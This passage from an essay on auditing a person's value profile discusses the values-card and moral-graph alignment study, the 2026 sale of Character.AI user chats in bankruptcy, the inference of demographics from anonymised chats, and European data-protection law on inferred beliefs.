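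A designer can start by interviewing people about their values, instead of inferring the values from behaviour and asking for approval afterwards. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot based on GPT-4 ask people what they pay attention to when they make a certain kind of choice. If someone answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing the slogan was meant to protect or when they had lived by it. It then wrote a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to, and the person could edit the card.

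A card is much more specific than a word such as "honesty". One sample card on honesty is about matching the strength of a statement to the evidence, another is about noticing how a listener might misunderstand, and a third is about whether one's words feel true to oneself. People who all say they value honesty may therefore hold different cards.

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to combine many people's cards into a guide for training AI systems, and set six criteria for the guide. They tested the method on 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl's question about abortion, a parent's about a son who won't do his homework, or a third user's about what weapons the rioters of 6 January used.

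| Criterion | What it requires | Main evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | Clear guidance in particular situations | Cards list what to attend to, and comparisons between them name a context |
| Generalizable | Values carry over to new situations | Participants picked cards from other questions as often as cards from their own (38.3 and 38.2 per cent) |
| Scalable | More participants produce wiser values | A value common among women with experience of the abortion decision rose in the ranking |
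| Robust | Outsiders cannot easily manipulate the result | People who began with ideological answers felt as well represented as others |
| Legitimate | The people affected endorse the values | 89 per cent thought that their value had ended up in a fair position |
| Auditable | People can trace where values came from and which ones shaped an answer | Each card leads back to a participant's interview |

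To compare cards, participants read short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. A change counted as wiser if the new value clarified what mattered in the old one, or balanced it with other concerns, so that the person no longer needed the old one in that context. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two cards. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, which was designed for web pages and counts indirect support. If some participants judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, both judgements count in D's favour.

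The main weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so agreement may partly reflect how persuasive GPT-4 is. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. An auditor could test for it with an equally persuasive story for the opposite change, and discard the arrow if most people accept that story too.

Some of the other evidence is also weaker than it looks. The cards from other questions had passed a filter for similarity to the participant's own value, so people could be expected to find them relevant. The scalability result concerns one value, which came up in about 13 of 60 conversations (22 per cent). The robustness test assumed that participants were well-meaning. The case study did not test a model trained on the graph, so a reader can trace a card back to an interview but cannot yet check whether the card shaped such a model's answers.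 All three researchers later contributed to *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which extends the approach from AI systems to institutions.

For one person's profile, the cards are more useful than the graph, because Maya can reject or rewrite each line. Her approval still needs a control, because in the study with the chatbot Day, people found that even answers based on random values were a little like them. An auditor could mix one of Maya's cards with four that belong to strangers, ask her which is hers, and repeat this with her other cards. If she is right much more often than one time in five, and still agrees with her cards a few months later, that is good evidence that they describe something she endorses.

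### Whether others use it only as agreed

An auditor can compare a list of who opened the profile and why with what Maya agreed to. The list may not show a copy made outside the system. The company that made the agreement may also sell the record or go bankrupt.

Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that users who asked the chatbot whether it would share their conversations could get the answer "Not without your explicit permission". But the privacy policy allowed Character.AI to transfer personal information if the company was sold. The company had updated the policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous"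 and wanted earlier versions on record, along with evidence of how users had learned of the changes.

On 16 November the company signed a contract to sell the platform to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC for $10 million. The contract required a court order allowing the transfer of the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The company's assurances about users' consent would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer did not promise any privacy rules after that.

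A week later, 42 attorneys general objected. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The chats came with internet addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. The attorneys general complained that the buyer would not have to honour deletion requests and could pass the data on, although the company had told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". After attorneys general gave an earlier warning in October, the court also ordered an independent ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to a release from North Carolina's attorney general covered in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

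The company replied on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. It denied that this was a sale to a data buyer, saying the new owner would run the service and users would keep their chat histories. It also said no accounts or data of users under 18 would be transferred. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

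Leaving out minors' accounts removes one serious objection. For adults, the company's distinction matters less than what the new owner may do with the chats. The company says the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but the November contract did not require the buyer to keep to them. A privacy specialist quoted by Smalley thinks the old policy would bind a buyer until users agreed to a change, while the attorneys general think the proposed terms would free the buyer from that policy. Maya's agreement with her assistant's maker should therefore state what happens to her profile in a sale and let her delete it before any transfer.

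### What anonymised chats still reveal

A company might offer to remove names before it shares a log. Zaman and Garimella tested how much protection this gives to users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated their own age, gender, religion or similar facts, then asked Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, to infer each user's country, gender and age group from the rest. They scored the answers with F1, which combines how often a label is right with how many of the true cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect result:

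| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The first 5 per cent of a person's history was often enough to infer their country and gender. The result for country partly reflects language, because anyone who writes in Portuguese is probably Brazilian.

The model made more errors for some groups than for others. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had asked technical questions, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group, and it labelled many fluent English speakers in Nigeria and Pakistan as American or British. The overall score doesn't show these differences, so an audit should also report a profile's accuracy for each group.

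The study did not measure values. The closest measures were religion and voting preference, which the model inferred from chats with scores of 0.71 and 0.52 for the 212 Indian users whose search histories were also available. The religion score is hard to interpret because, if four-fifths of these users were Hindu, as in India as a whole, calling everyone Hindu would also score about 0.71. A log clearly still contains a good deal of personal information after explicit statements are removed, but this result is weak evidence that a person's beliefs can still be inferred from it.

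### Inferred beliefs in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveal religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Data can be covered even if they reveal a belief only indirectly. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian rule under which officials' published declarations named their partners, the EU's Court of Justice held that the same protection covers those names, because they can indirectly reveal sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A false inference that Maya is a Buddhist could therefore be protected too.

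The regulation does not define a philosophical belief. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court, said in 1982 that philosophical convictions must be reasonably serious, coherent and important. By that test, a habit of buying cheap eggs would not count, but a principled objection to caging animals probably would. None of these cases concerned a score on a list of psychological values, and a high score for universalism might or might not count as a philosophical belief. A careful designer would ask for explicit consent before calculating such a score.

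Zaman and Garimella repeat a complaint by the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt that European law gives people rights over the data collected about them but almost none over what companies infer. Given the rulings on sensitive data, this is too sweeping for inferred beliefs. The complaint is stronger when someone wants to correct an inference, because no document such as a receipt can prove "benevolence: 4.7" wrong. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that the accuracy of data depends on why they are held. A later change of heart would therefore make Maya's profile inaccurate if it is meant to guide this week's shopping, but not if it is meant to describe what she valued in October.

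### Who holds the record and who can contest it

If Maya keeps the log on her own computer for purely personal use, the GDPR does not apply to her, and no bankruptcy court can sell it with a company's assets. She can also delete it without asking anyone. But an outside auditor depends on her for access, and she could change the entries for an embarrassing week before showing anyone the log. If a company keeps a copy, independent checks are easier, but more people can see her data. One compromise is to keep the log on her device and give the auditor only the codes of the hash chain. The auditor can use them to detect whether she has changed an entry without learning what it said, as long as the codes include random data to prevent guessing.

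Maya should be able to dispute an entry, any inference drawn from it and how someone uses it, since these can go wrong separately. If an insurer relied heavily on her profile, she might also have a right to human review. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it, and a value score could be treated the same way. Her father has an interest too, because her messages describe his health and he never agreed to the log.

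People who know they are being watched may act differently. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects had dropped after the 2013 reports of mass surveillance by the US government. A user who knows that talking about self-harm raises her risk score might stop mentioning it, which would make the record least reliable where she most needs help. Rewards can also distort the record. If the insurer gave discounts for benevolence, Maya might double her gifts to flood relief. Her entries would be genuine, her choices could be consistent, and the profile could predict them perfectly, but the gifts would no longer be good evidence that she cares about flood victims. The auditor needs to know who sees the scores and what depends on them.

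### Whether anyone can audit the values themselves

Suppose an auditor reports that Maya's values fail because she puts saving money above the welfare of hens. If the stated standard is "Buy no eggs from caged hens", her receipts can show that she broke it. But calling her values bad also requires the premise that people ought to follow this rule, which the record of her behaviour cannot establish.

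Accountants disagree about how to value a brand or a forest, but auditors can still usefully report whether accounts follow the adopted rules, leaving the choice of rules to others. Similarly, a moral graph can show which of two values most participants considered wiser. A similar vote in 1850 might have approved of slavery, and an auditor could have certified that the organisers counted it correctly, but this would not have shown that the majority was right.

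People can still criticise someone's values in other ways. An investigator can check whether the flood charity delivers aid, and a friend can ask Maya whether she would accept for a dog what she accepts for a hen. Either might give her a good reason to change, though she might have a good answer. If there are moral truths, such arguments may be the way to find them. But their conclusions would be moral ones that others can dispute. An employer or insurer who recorded such a conclusion as a failed audit would be presenting its own moral judgement as a finding about her.
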